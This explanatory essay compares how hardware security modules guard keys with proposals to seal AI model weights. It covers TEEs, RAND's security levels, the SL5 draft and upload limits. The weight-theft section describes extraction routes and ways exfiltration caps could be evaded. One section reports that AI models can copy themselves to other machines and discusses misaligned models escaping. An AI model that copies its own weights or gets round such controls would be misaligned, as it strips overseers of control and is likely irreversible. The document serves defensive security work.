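# Sealing AI model weights in hardware that never releases them

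## What a hardware security module does, and how model weights differ from keys

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores cryptographic keys and performs operations with them on request. Certificate authorities use HSMs to sign the certificates behind secure websites, and banks use them to process payments. A program can use a key inside the device without receiving the key itself. An intruder who takes over a computer connected to the HSM can sign data with the key while the access lasts, but cannot copy the key.

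Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the model's code, they are enough to run it, so they are the obvious target for theft. The research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense. The thief still needs computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens of text, and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked irreversibly.

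Sealed weights exist in readable form only inside protected hardware that runs the model but offers no way to read them out. Sealing is meant to protect a model's weights the way an HSM protects a key. This could plausibly work because, as RAND observed, most uses of a model's weights do not require free read access to them. People who use a model want its answers, much as people who use a signing key want signatures.

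### One signing request

A software company might sign its updates so that customers' computers can reject forged ones. The signing key sits in an HSM, and the company's build server sends requests to the HSM through PKCS#11, a programming interface maintained by the standards body OASIS. The *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) explains that the application has the device perform cryptographic operations, so private keys never leave the device.

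The build server first computes a hash of the update, a fingerprint that is 32 bytes long regardless of the file's size. It opens a session with the HSM, logs in with a PIN and searches for the signing key. The search returns a handle, a number that stands for the key. The server then sends the handle, the name of a signature algorithm and the hash. The device computes the signature with the key and sends back 64 bytes.

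With the common algorithm ECDSA on the P-256 curve, the private key is a whole number $d$. The device draws a fresh random number $k$ and multiplies a fixed, public point on the curve by $k$. One coordinate of the result gives a number $r$. With $z$ for the hash and $n$ for a public constant, the device then computes

$$s = k^{-1}(z + r\,d) \bmod n$$

and returns the pair $(r, s)$. Customers' computers check the pair against the company's public key. The two secrets in the formula, $d$ and $k$, stay inside.

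This arrangement protects the key well against copying but much less against misuse. The PIN may pass through the server's operating system, where, OASIS warns, a rogue program can capture it or change commands sent to the device. PKCS#11 does not limit which of the device's operations a logged-in user may run. An owner can set a key to require the PIN again for every signature, which slows an intruder down, but a program that has captured the PIN can supply it each time.

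### The attributes that make a key non-exportable

A non-exportable key is one that the device will use but never output in readable form. In PKCS#11 this comes down to a handful of true-or-false attributes stored with each key. The 2023 specification from OASIS, version 3.1, defines five that matter. (Version 3.2 was in public review until May 2026, ahead of a vote to make it a standard, according to OASIS (2026).)

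| Attribute | Protective value | What it guarantees | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CKA_SENSITIVE` | true | The device will not output the key in plaintext | The user can switch it on; nobody can switch it off |
| `CKA_EXTRACTABLE` | false | The device will not output the key even in encrypted form | The user can change it to false; nobody can change it back |
| `CKA_ALWAYS_SENSITIVE` | true | The key has been sensitive for its whole life on the device | The device alone |
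| `CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE` | true | The key has never been extractable on the device | The device alone |
| `CKA_LOCAL` | true | The device generated the key itself, or copied it from one that it had generated | The device alone |

A key can be both sensitive and extractable, which means it may leave the device "wrapped", or encrypted under another key. Thales' *PKCS #11 Attributes*, documentation from a large HSM maker, describes the two attributes this way. Owners have good reasons to allow wrapping, especially backup. But anyone who holds the wrapping key in readable form outside the device can decrypt the exported key. PKCS#11 therefore has another attribute that lets a key be wrapped only by keys an administrator has marked as trusted. Even so, attackers have sometimes extracted protected keys by combining calls that were each permitted, which is called a composition attack.

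The last three rows of the table record a key's history. If a developer generates a key on a laptop, imports it into an HSM and marks it sensitive and unextractable, the first two attributes are set correctly, but the laptop still holds a copy. `CKA_LOCAL` will be false because the HSM did not generate the key, and no program can set it to true. An auditor who wants to know whether a key has ever existed outside the hardware has to check the history attributes as well as the current settings.

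The same check applies to a model. Weights come out of a training run, usually on a large cluster of machines. A developer who trains a model in the ordinary way and then loads it into sealed hardware is in the same position as the developer with the laptop. The seal covers only the loaded copy, not any weights left on the training cluster or in its storage and backups.

The attributes also don't show whether a program is talking to real hardware. PKCS#11 specifies an interface, and OASIS states that the "device" behind it may be software running on a server, so even five reassuring values are only what the library reports. The usage guide suggests a remedy but treats it as outside the standard's scope. The manufacturer builds a key pair into each device, and an authority signs a certificate for it. A program checks the certificate, sends the device a message that changes every time, and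 asks for a signature that only the built-in key could make. A valid signature shows that the program is talking to genuine hardware. AI accelerators use the same principle, which is called attestation.

### Tamper response and zeroisation

Attributes don't protect against physical attacks, so HSM makers also build to FIPS 140-3, the US government standard for cryptographic modules. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019) covers physical security, interfaces, software and the handling of secrets, and laboratories validate products against it at graded levels. At the stricter levels, the device must respond to tampering as well as show evidence of it. AMD's *Physical Security* describes the response as immediate zeroisation, in which the device automatically erases every unprotected secret as soon as it detects tampering. Level 4, the highest, extends detection and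 response to the entire enclosure and adds protection against attackers who deliberately induce faults. Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* describes one way to build this, using a foil that triggers erasure when someone cuts it or attacks it with chemicals.

Zeroisation is a drastic defence, but HSM owners can tolerate it partly because keys are small. A device can overwrite a 32-byte key almost instantly, and the owner can keep a spare copy in a second HSM.

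### How a model runs, and where its weights sit

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Three English words make about four tokens. This meaning is unrelated to PKCS#11's use of "token" for the cryptographic device. The heavy arithmetic happens on an accelerator, a chip built for AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. An ordinary computer, called the host, controls the accelerator and sends it work. "Host" also includes that computer's system software.

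Before the first request, the host reads the weights from storage and copies them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged beside the accelerator, where they stay while the model is in use. When a user sends a question, the host converts it into tokens and sends them to the accelerator. The accelerator reads weights from HBM, multiplies them by numbers representing the text so far, and computes a score for every possible next token. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts the next round. A reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 rounds.

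Running a model resembles the signing request in that the hardware takes a small input, applies a secret to it, and returns a small output. In an ordinary deployment, though, the secret isn't locked away. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the weights as plaintext in the host's memory and on the links between chips. Anyone with enough privilege on the machine, or with physical access to it, can read them there.

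The usual way to seal model weights in hardware is to run the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the machine's operator and operating system cannot read or alter. Running a whole workload inside TEEs is called confidential computing. On the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, Intel's TDX runs a virtual machine on the host's processor in memory encrypted with keys that the rest of the host never has. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area to the GPUs by encrypting traffic between the processor and the GPUs and between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid assumed that this protection works and measured its overhead, but did not test whether it holds against an attacker.

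Attestation lets a remote party check a TEE before sending it anything secret. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The remote party can then compare the signed measurement with the one it expects. Attestation shows that the device is genuine, as the exchange with an HSM's built-in key does, and also shows which software the device has loaded.

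A TEE differs from an HSM in that it isolates whatever program its owner puts inside. If that program includes a function that writes the weights to a disk, the TEE will execute it. A matching attestation report shows only that the expected program is running, so somebody still has to read the program and confirm that it cannot release the weights.

### The gap in numbers

A 256-bit key occupies 32 bytes. A model with one trillion parameters (the individual weights) stored at 8 bits each occupies one terabyte. In 2024, RAND likewise put the weights of leading models in the terabyte range.

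Large models often use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. Of the models Asad and Grunseid ran, MiniMax-M2.7 activates 6 billion of its 229 billion parameters per token, and a Qwen3.5 model activates 17 billion of its 397 billion. For a trillion-parameter model, 50 billion active parameters is a reasonable assumption. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, and the accelerator has to fetch it from HBM.

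| | One P-256 signature | One token from the example model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the whole secret | 32 bytes | 1 terabyte | about 31 billion |
| Amount of the secret read | 32 bytes | 50 gigabytes | about 1.6 billion |
| Arithmetic | about 100,000 multiplications | about 100 billion operations | about 1 million |

The figure of 100,000 is a rough count. The textbook way to multiply a curve point by a 256-bit number takes about 256 doublings and 128 additions of points, though faster methods exist. These steps need about 4,000 multiplications of 256-bit numbers, and a processor builds each of those from 16 or more multiplications of 64-bit numbers. But a 64-bit multiplication is much more work than the 8-bit ones that suffice for a model. Counting each as 64 small multiplications lowers the last ratio from a million to about 16,000, which still calls for a very different class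 of machine.

The figure of fifty gigabytes of memory traffic per token applies when the accelerator is generating one user's reply and doing nothing else. Operators normally process many requests together, so each reading of a weight serves several users. This reduces the memory traffic per token but not the arithmetic.

HSMs on sale today work at a far smaller scale than the example model requires. According to the July 2026 datasheet for Thales' *Luna Network HSM 7*, the top version has 64 megabytes of memory and can produce 22,000 P-256 signatures a second, or 10,000 with the older RSA-2048 algorithm. The appliance typically draws 84 watts, less than many laptop chargers can supply. Its memory would hold about two million bare 256-bit keys, but storing the example model would take more than 15,000 of these appliances. Generating 22,000 tokens a second, to match the signature rate, would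 require 2.2 quadrillion operations a second. If users didn't share reads of the weights, it would also require reading 1.1 petabytes of weights a second.

So no one is going to run a large model inside a current HSM. The weights have to be spread across several mainstream accelerators. Asad and Grunseid found 183 gigabytes of usable memory on an Nvidia B200, so the example model needs at least six of them to hold its weights, not counting working data. The protected boundary would have to enclose a group of large, hot chips and the links between them, rather than the one small, cool box that an HSM maker has to protect.

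RAND also expected the large size of leading models to make theft easier to notice or prevent. Through a hidden channel that leaks 1,000 bits a second, a 256-bit key leaks in about a quarter of a second, while a terabyte of weights takes some 250 years. Even over an ordinary 10-gigabit network link at full speed, the terabyte takes more than 13 minutes. A thief might accept a less precise copy; several of the models in Asad and Grunseid's tests run with 4-bit weights, which would halve the times for the terabyte. Even then, slow leaks that would expose a key are far less dangerous for a model, and the serious danger comes from fast paths, such as the network and the links to the host.

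### Code, outputs and theft

An HSM performs a few operations that hardly ever change. Every device that makes P-256 signatures uses the same formula, so a laboratory can examine an implementation closely and its findings stay useful for years. Thales does let customers load their own code into the Luna, but most owners of a signing key have no need to. Model code changes much faster. Asad and Grunseid measured several versions of two competing packages for serving models over a few weeks, and much of the slowdown they first saw disappeared once they applied patches. No operator would turn down improvements like that to keep an old security review valid. But each new version changes the fingerprint that attestation reports and could contain a new way for the weights to leak.

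Signatures and model outputs also differ in how much they reveal. A single signature yields one equation, the one above, with two unknowns, $d$ and $k$. Each further signature adds an equation but also a new $k$, so even an observer with a million signatures has one more unknown than equations. (The public key determines $d$ in principle, but computing $d$ from it is far beyond any ordinary computer.) This protection depends on using a fresh random $k$ for each signature. If a device uses the same $k$ for two different hashes, subtracting one equation from the other gives $k = (z_1 - z_2)/(s_1 - s_2) \bmod n$, and either equation then gives $d$. HSM makers therefore take great care over their random number generators, and signatures made with properly generated random numbers are safe to publish.

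No comparable precaution exists for a model, because the more useful its outputs are, the more they show what it can do. Even if the weights are sealed, someone who collects enough outputs can train another model to imitate the first, a practice called distillation, and acquire much of its ability.

Model weights also differ from keys in what their owner can do after a theft. A company that loses a signing key can revoke the certificate, generate a new key and sign its software again. This is expensive and embarrassing, but it limits the damage, because a signing key is valuable only while other people's computers accept its signatures, and the owners of those computers can make them stop. A stolen decryption key can also be replaced, though the thief can still use it to read whatever they have already recorded. A stolen model runs without anyone else's acceptance, so the copy will work as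 well as before even if the developer trains a successor, changes every password and rebuilds the data centre. It loses value only as newer models overtake it.

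## Stating what a sealed model must guarantee

The idea of an HSM for model weights has come up in online discussions of how to stop an AI from copying itself. A company might also use one to install its closed model on a customer's premises. In 2024 RAND worked out the idea in more detail, after interviewing about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry.

### RAND's five levels

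RAND defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop and listed measures for each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption on a best-effort basis and a log of who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage only on servers, with the encryption keys in a key management system |
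| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | No direct read access, even for authorised staff |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, and a hardware limit on how much data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or "HSM variants for ML" |

Something like a seal first appears at SL3, where staff have to work through restricted interfaces. RAND describes three kinds of interface. The first is a reviewed service that accepts text and returns only tokens or their scores. The second is a disconnected room where engineers can use the weights freely, provided no electronic storage goes in or out. The third is a server where researchers can run any code, but which releases data too slowly for anyone to copy the weights in a reasonable time.

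RAND's example figures for the slow server are inconsistent, though. RAND suggests capping total output at under 1% of the size of the weights per year, but also suggests giving each researcher a gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. For a one-terabyte model, one researcher's allowance is 1.2% of the weights' size per year, and 50 researchers' allowances add up to 60%. RAND also advises developers to assume that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory. If so, an attacker who controlled every account could extract the weights within two months.

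At SL4, RAND recommends confidential computing with three conditions:

- The TEE has to resist physical attack.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the TEE and stay there.
- The TEE may run only audited, signed code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs nothing but its response.

RAND included the technology because its experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was important, even though it was not ready for production in mid-2024. The GPU versions at that time did not meet the first condition.

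The "HSM variants" at SL5 are stricter. At SL4 the encrypted weights can be stored on an ordinary disk as long as the key stays in the TEE, but at SL5 the weights may exist only inside the TEE. The device may only run the model and fine-tune it (train it further). The hardware has to enforce these limits, so that a mistaken or malicious signature on new software can't remove them. RAND also wants a tamperproof enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard only goes up to Level 4, so this looks like a mistake.

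RAND judged this approach far more robust than the others in its report, by analogy with certificate authorities' root keys, which are extremely sensitive but constantly in use. But it knew of no existing implementation and left open the difficult questions of whether a device can copy its weights to another when demand rises, how many chips can keep their weights synchronised during training, and how designers can stop the weights from leaking through the results. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, based on an interview with two of RAND's authors, cites such hardware as an example of measures that could take five years to put in place.

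Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, has since examined confidential computing in more depth in a whitepaper with the AI developer Anthropic. More recently, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted formal requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, publishing version 0.1 in March 2026. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It requires every system with direct access to the weights to be in isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, and it requires accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the host. Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators did not yet fully meet these requirements.

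### Four guarantees that "non-exportable" can blur

"Non-exportable" almost fully describes what an owner wants for a key in an HSM, but for a model it could mean any of four guarantees. A system can provide one of these without providing the next.

The narrowest guarantee is that no command returns the weights. Leaving out an export function is not enough to ensure this. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position, which a user could call repeatedly until they had the whole model. RAND also warns against letting engineers choose any loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors during training. Developers often include terms that depend directly on the weights. An engineer who could write any formula could set the "loss" equal to one weight and read its value. The guarantee therefore has to cover every sequence of commands as well as each command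 separately.

A server can meet that standard while another copy of the weights sits on an ordinary disk, so the owner also needs to know that no readable copy exists outside the boundary. Besides the leftovers from training, RAND mentions backups and copies that researchers meant to be temporary. Attackers got at Uber's user records this way, through database backups in a less secure environment, so better security on the main database would not have stopped them.

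Even if the developer destroys every stray copy of the weights and the sealed copy never leaves the hardware, a customer could still imitate the model by training another model on its outputs (distillation). To prevent this, the system would have to guarantee that no one can build a near-equivalent from what leaves the hardware. Outputs can also reveal actual weights. RAND cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to several OpenAI models to recover their embedding matrices, the tables of numbers that link tokens to the rest of the model. RAND's experts disagreed about whether someone could extract a full set of weights this way, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

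No useful model can fully meet this third guarantee, so a developer who claims it should state how good a copy the system prevents and how many outputs they assume the attacker has.

Finally, someone can use a sealed model without authorisation. Even if the model answers only a few hundred questions a day, too few to train a rival model on, an intruder with a stolen password can use those questions to plan an attack. If the device needs no authorisation to start, a thief can steal the whole server and run it elsewhere. RAND acknowledges that its HSM variant does not protect against abuse of legitimate interfaces and leaves that to other measures.

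Most commercial AI services work on the last guarantee first. They check passwords and block suspicious requests, often while the weights sit unencrypted in the memory of the service's machines. Even strict controls of this kind don't show how well the weights are protected, though a customer who sees them may reasonably conclude that the model is secure.

All four guarantees concern secrecy or control, so a system could meet them and still run a sabotaged model. Thiergart and colleagues treat the integrity and availability of the model as separate objectives, and also want to protect the research and software behind it.

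### Whom the boundary must keep out

HSMs are best at handling a remote intruder who controls the host. The guarantee about commands must hold even when every request is hostile. From SL3 upwards, RAND advises assuming that attackers know of software flaws that the defenders don't.

A cloud operator is harder to exclude because it owns the machines. Irregular describes three parties to a typical AI service: the company that built the model, the user with sensitive data, and the provider that hosts the service. The provider must not be able to see the weights or the data, even while its hardware processes both. TEEs are meant to prevent this access. But some of the operator's employees can physically open the machines, and a design that keeps out a curious administrator may not stop a technician with laboratory equipment.

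Insiders at the developer can defeat a TEE without attacking it. If the same person can write and approve the code that runs beside the weights, they can add an export function, and attestation will still succeed. RAND therefore asks for at least two people to approve sensitive changes at SL3, and for a delay of about 24 hours at SL4 so that others have time to object. It also says that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights at SL3.

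Background checks alone are unlikely to stop insiders from helping an attacker. RAND's experts estimated a more than 80% chance that a top-tier state operation could place its own candidate inside an average technology company. An employee may also help a foreign agency unknowingly, because the agency can pose as a campaign group whose aims the employee shares.

A state with physical access is the most demanding human adversary. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker that SL5 has to withstand as comparable to 1,000 individuals whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. They would work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and could draw on infrastructure and access their state had built up over decades. The makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks they undertake to resist, so a product can do everything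 its maker promises and still be defenceless against a state with physical access.

It isn't clear that anyone can build a system to withstand such an attacker. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim to have reached SL5 deserves more suspicion than one to have reached SL2, because experts largely agree about what SL2 requires.

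The model itself may also try to get out. Landymore reports in *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that Palisade Research, an AI safety group, found that AI models can copy themselves onto other machines without human help. The safety researcher Jan Leike argues, in a piece shared in *linkpost for jan leike on self exfiltration*, that a model could escape because it is misaligned and doesn't follow its developer's intent that it stay put, or because a person misuses it by telling it to leave. Either kind of escape would probably be irreversible, because copies are easy to make and hard to track down.

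Sealing should help prevent a model from copying its own weights. A model that works as an agent acts through tools, such as a program that runs commands on a computer, and it can copy its weights if those tools can reach a readable copy. Thiergart and colleagues propose that AI models run their research experiments outside the Weight Enclaves, which puts a barrier between the tools and the weights. But they mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, where the model might well write the software that handles its own weights. The model would then be an insider, like the employee who adds an export function. The draft lists misaligned models as a distinct insider threat but does not yet include measures specific to them.

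After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, *…but have the weights left the server?* argued that OpenAI should have to show that its escaped model had not left a copy running elsewhere, though the commentary called such a copy fairly unlikely. A developer with ordinary servers would struggle to prove that no copy exists. If the weights were sealed, the developer could at least identify the hardware that would have had to fail for a copy to get out.

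### Questions for anyone who claims to have sealed weights

People who have doubts about TEEs can struggle to turn them into a clear checklist of problems, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* observes. (MIRI is a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI.) A reviewer could begin with these questions:

1. Which of the four guarantees does the claim cover? "The weights never leave the hardware" leaves out both imitation and unauthorised use.
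2. What exactly is inside the boundary? The answer should name every chip, link and program that handles readable weights.
3. Where did the weights exist before sealing, and what happened to each copy? Ask about checkpoints, backups and researchers' working files.
4. What can the system output, including during debugging, fine-tuning and maintenance? Someone should have tried to recover weights by repeating and combining the permitted operations.
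5. Does hardware enforce the limits, or does signed software? If software does, find out who can sign a new version and whether one person can do it alone.
6. How much data can leave in a month through all accounts and channels together? Compare the total with the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.
7. Which attackers does the threat model exclude? Look in particular for physical attacks, the cloud operator and the developer's own staff.
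8. What could someone do with a stolen password, or with the whole machine?
9. What can the model's own tools reach, and does the model write any of the code that runs beside its weights?
10. Who outside the company has tried to get the weights out, and how much access did they have? At SL4, RAND wants a team to start from the server that holds the weights and look for ways to move data out.

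## Choosing between a sealed chip, server or building

The boundary of an HSM is the case around the device, but the owner of a model in a data centre has to choose where to draw it. It can go around each accelerator, the server that holds several of them, or the whole building. This choice determines which parts have to work correctly for the weights to stay secret. Security engineers call those parts the trusted computing base and try to keep it small, because a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

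| Boundary | What the owner has to trust | What can be hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | The chip, its maker, its firmware and the model code that runs on it | The host's processor, operating system and drivers, and whoever runs them |
| Server | All of the above, plus the host's processor and its maker, and the operating system, drivers and serving software inside the TEE | The rest of the host's software, its storage and network, and the cloud operator's administrators |
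| Building | The people who enter, the walls, and the equipment that controls what leaves | Everything beyond the walls, including the rest of the developer's own network |

Commercial products mostly seal the server. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for sealing both the chip and the building, in case one fails.

### The accelerator alone

Thiergart and colleagues require every accelerator in a Weight Enclave to be an independent security domain. Each accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can access, and even a host with full privileges can't override that. Weights and questions arrive encrypted and become readable only inside the accelerator, which encrypts the results before the host can access them. Accelerators that share a model must also check one another's identity without the host's help and encrypt the traffic between them.

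Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built a boundary of this kind at Huawei's research centre in Zurich. They used an existing accelerator, Huawei's Ascend 910A, and changed its firmware and drivers but not its hardware. The model's owner does not have to trust anything on the host, including its processor. The accelerator contains a small HSM of its own, which holds the keys. One run works like this:

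1. The model's owner and the user each agree a secret key with the accelerator, after checking a signed measurement of its firmware.
2. On a trusted machine, the owner encrypts the weights and the compiled code that goes with them. The host copies both into the accelerator's HBM, still encrypted, along with the user's encrypted question.
3. The host gives the order to run. The accelerator responds by cutting off the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the question and the working data.
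4. Once the accelerator's memory manager confirms the cut, the accelerator checks that the host has not tampered with the sequence of operations, then decrypts the weights in place.
5. The accelerator runs the model, encrypts the result with the user's key and reopens only the memory that holds the result.
6. Before the next question, the accelerator overwrites the old one with zeros. The weights stay locked until the session ends, when the accelerator clears them too.

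The lock has to come before decryption, or a hostile host could read the decrypted weights before the lock takes effect. If the host interrupts the process, the confirmation never arrives and decryption never starts. The firmware also blocks debugging commands, which would normally let the host inspect the accelerator's memory.

Dhar and colleagues compared their system with 13 earlier ones and found only two that removed the host completely from the trusted parts. They judged both impractical for large models. In their own tests, their system generally added less than 0.1% to the time needed to answer a question for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

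Those tests used one card with 32 gigabytes of memory, though, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. The one-terabyte example model would need at least 32 such cards, so its owner would depend on encrypted links between accelerators, which a test on one card can't cover.

Dhar and colleagues also argue that a cloud operator with physical access cannot compromise the device, because everything that enters or leaves it is encrypted. This encryption helps against someone who taps the cable to the host, but it does little against someone who opens the chip's packaging, because the weights are decrypted in HBM while the model runs. The SL5 draft therefore calls for tamper protection around the compute cores and memory. Dhar and colleagues leave out of scope both side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use, and users who try to reconstruct the model by querying it.

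A small boundary can also let out more data than a large one. In this design, the accelerator returns a score for every possible next token, and software outside the boundary picks one. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score, the accelerator sends out 200,000 bytes for each token of the reply, whereas the chosen token's ID would fit in 17 bits. Only the user can decrypt the scores, but the user may be trying to steal the model, and full scores are much more useful than plain text for reconstructing parts of it.

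An owner who wants to seal the weights inside the accelerator needs the manufacturer's cooperation. The 910A accepts only firmware signed by Huawei, so no customer could have made these changes alone. Other chips may need new circuits, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that buyers have to ask for these during the design phase, years before delivery. They also advise buyers to test a sample of the chips on arrival to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

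### The server

In today's products, the boundary encloses a TEE on the host's processor and the protected GPUs it works with. Nvidia has published a reference architecture for companies that want to run someone else's closed model on their own premises. The model arrives fully encrypted, and attestation checks the hardware and the software stack. The developer keeps exclusive control of the weights and source code. The customer controls the inputs, where the outputs go and what the system may log.

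This boundary is convenient because the whole serving program fits inside it. The program can pick tokens and combine many users' requests without exposing anything to the host, and it can send out text instead of scores.

Using a server protected by processor TEEs means trusting many more components. Dhar and colleagues object that researchers have repeatedly broken these TEEs through side channels, and that a protected virtual machine adds an entire operating system to the trusted parts. The GPUs don't provide an independent second barrier. Thiergart and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on the processor's TEE. An attacker who breaks into that TEE may also reach the weights on the GPUs.

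The server boundary is also growing. Nvidia's Rubin generation extends encryption to a whole rack. VentureBeat reports that the links between GPUs in a Rubin NVL72 rack have a combined bandwidth of 260 terabytes a second, twice that of the previous generation and enough to move a terabyte in about four milliseconds. GPUs that share a model need such fast links, so an owner who wants to protect the weights by limiting bandwidth has to draw the boundary around the whole group rather than a single accelerator.

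### The building

A Weight Enclave is an isolated network inside a larger network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues propose doing training, question answering and research on the model's internal workings inside it. Code must be tested and signed before it enters, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside. Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves. Large transfers between them therefore travel on encrypted physical media, which might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

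The physical rules come from US government standards for rooms that handle classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure, with interlocking double doors at every entrance and no wireless devices inside. The racks that process protected models need shielding that weakens radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own building or only a separate room or rack.

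RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a facility with a narrower job. It runs models that someone has already trained, and it aims to protect them at SL5. The design has three main elements:

- **Partitioning** divides the facility into separate compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one does not automatically get the rest.
- **One-way data diodes** are links that can physically carry data in only one direction. An engineer can build one from an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. Weights can't flow back along a link that only carries questions in.
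- **Formally verified protocols** govern the messages that pass between compartments. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design follows its specification for every possible message, including those that no tester would think to try.

The diodes handle the inbound side, but answers still have to leave, so much of the security depends on the outbound path. A proof that the protocol follows its specification helps only if the specification is right. If the specification allows replies of any length, a protocol can follow it perfectly and still leak the weights.

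RAND says that builders could implement such a facility today with proven technologies. This is more optimistic than its 2024 report, in which RAND said it knew of no existing "HSM variant" for AI models. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so such a facility is unlikely to be on sale soon.

### A limit on how fast data can leave

An HSM protects a key by having no command to export it. That assurance is harder to give for a building full of changing software, but the building's owner can make export too slow to be worth attempting. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that stolen weights have to leave a data centre either physically or through its network connection. If guards and walls stop the physical route, only the network connection remains. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) concludes that if only 10 gigabytes leave,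 nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used.

This guarantee is unusually strong because it holds even if the attacker controls every computer inside, as long as the limit on outgoing traffic holds. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware to enforce the limit for a Weight Enclave, as a hard cap for when monitoring fails. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests cables that physically cannot send data quickly, and splitters that copy the outgoing signal to several independent counters.

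The time a thief needs is

$$t = \frac{c\,S}{f\,B}$$

where $S$ is the size of the weights in bits, $B$ is the speed of the outgoing link in bits per second, $c$ is the fraction of the original size that remains after compression, and $f$ is the share of the link that the thief can use unnoticed. With no compression and the whole link available, a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8 million seconds at 1 megabit a second.

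| Speed of outgoing link | Full terabyte | Copy one-tenth the size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 9 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 93 days |

The right-hand column allows for the tenfold reduction in size that RAND advises developers to assume. A cap that seems low enough to protect the full weights can be far too high for a compressed copy, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) also warns. Smaller models need a lower cap for the same reason. If a developer produces a 100-gigabyte model nearly as good as the original, the link has to be ten times slower to protect it for as long.

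In practice a thief can rarely use the whole link. Redwood Research expects that sending large amounts of fake traffic for months would be hard to hide, so the thief might have to conceal data in replies to real users, who would notice if the quality dropped. If only 1% of the link is usable, all the times in the table become 100 times longer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) estimates how likely it is that each token came from the claimed model without tampering, and uses this to derive an upper bound on how much hidden data the replies could carry.

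Redwood also suggests regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons. The model still gives the same answers, but pieces of the weights copied at different times no longer fit together unless the thief works out how to realign them.

### When legitimate output is too large

The cap also limits legitimate traffic. At 17 bits per token, a link of 1 megabit per second carries about 59,000 tokens a second, or about 10 million replies of 500 tokens each day. That would be plenty for a government agency or many research teams. But a public service that sends a billion such replies a day needs about 98 megabits per second. At that speed the full terabyte could leak in less than a day, so no cap would both serve those users and protect the weights.

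Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap assumes the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and that the developer needs other controls where this is false. They have not set a threshold for how much larger the weights must be. A lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research has more control over what has to leave the enclave. It can put systems that need a lot of data inside, remove the model's intermediate reasoning from replies, or send out only a plan for an experiment and let weaker models outside carry it out.

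A developer can also compress the replies. Redwood Research proposes keeping identical copies of a weaker model, one whose theft would not matter much, inside and outside the boundary. Both copies predict the strong model's next token, and the inner data centre sends only enough information to correct the prediction. If the weak model gave the correct token a probability $p$, the correction takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. A token predicted with 90% confidence needs 0.15 bits, while one given a probability of one in a thousand needs about 10. Redwood thinks an average of 0.1 bits per token is plausible in an optimistic case.

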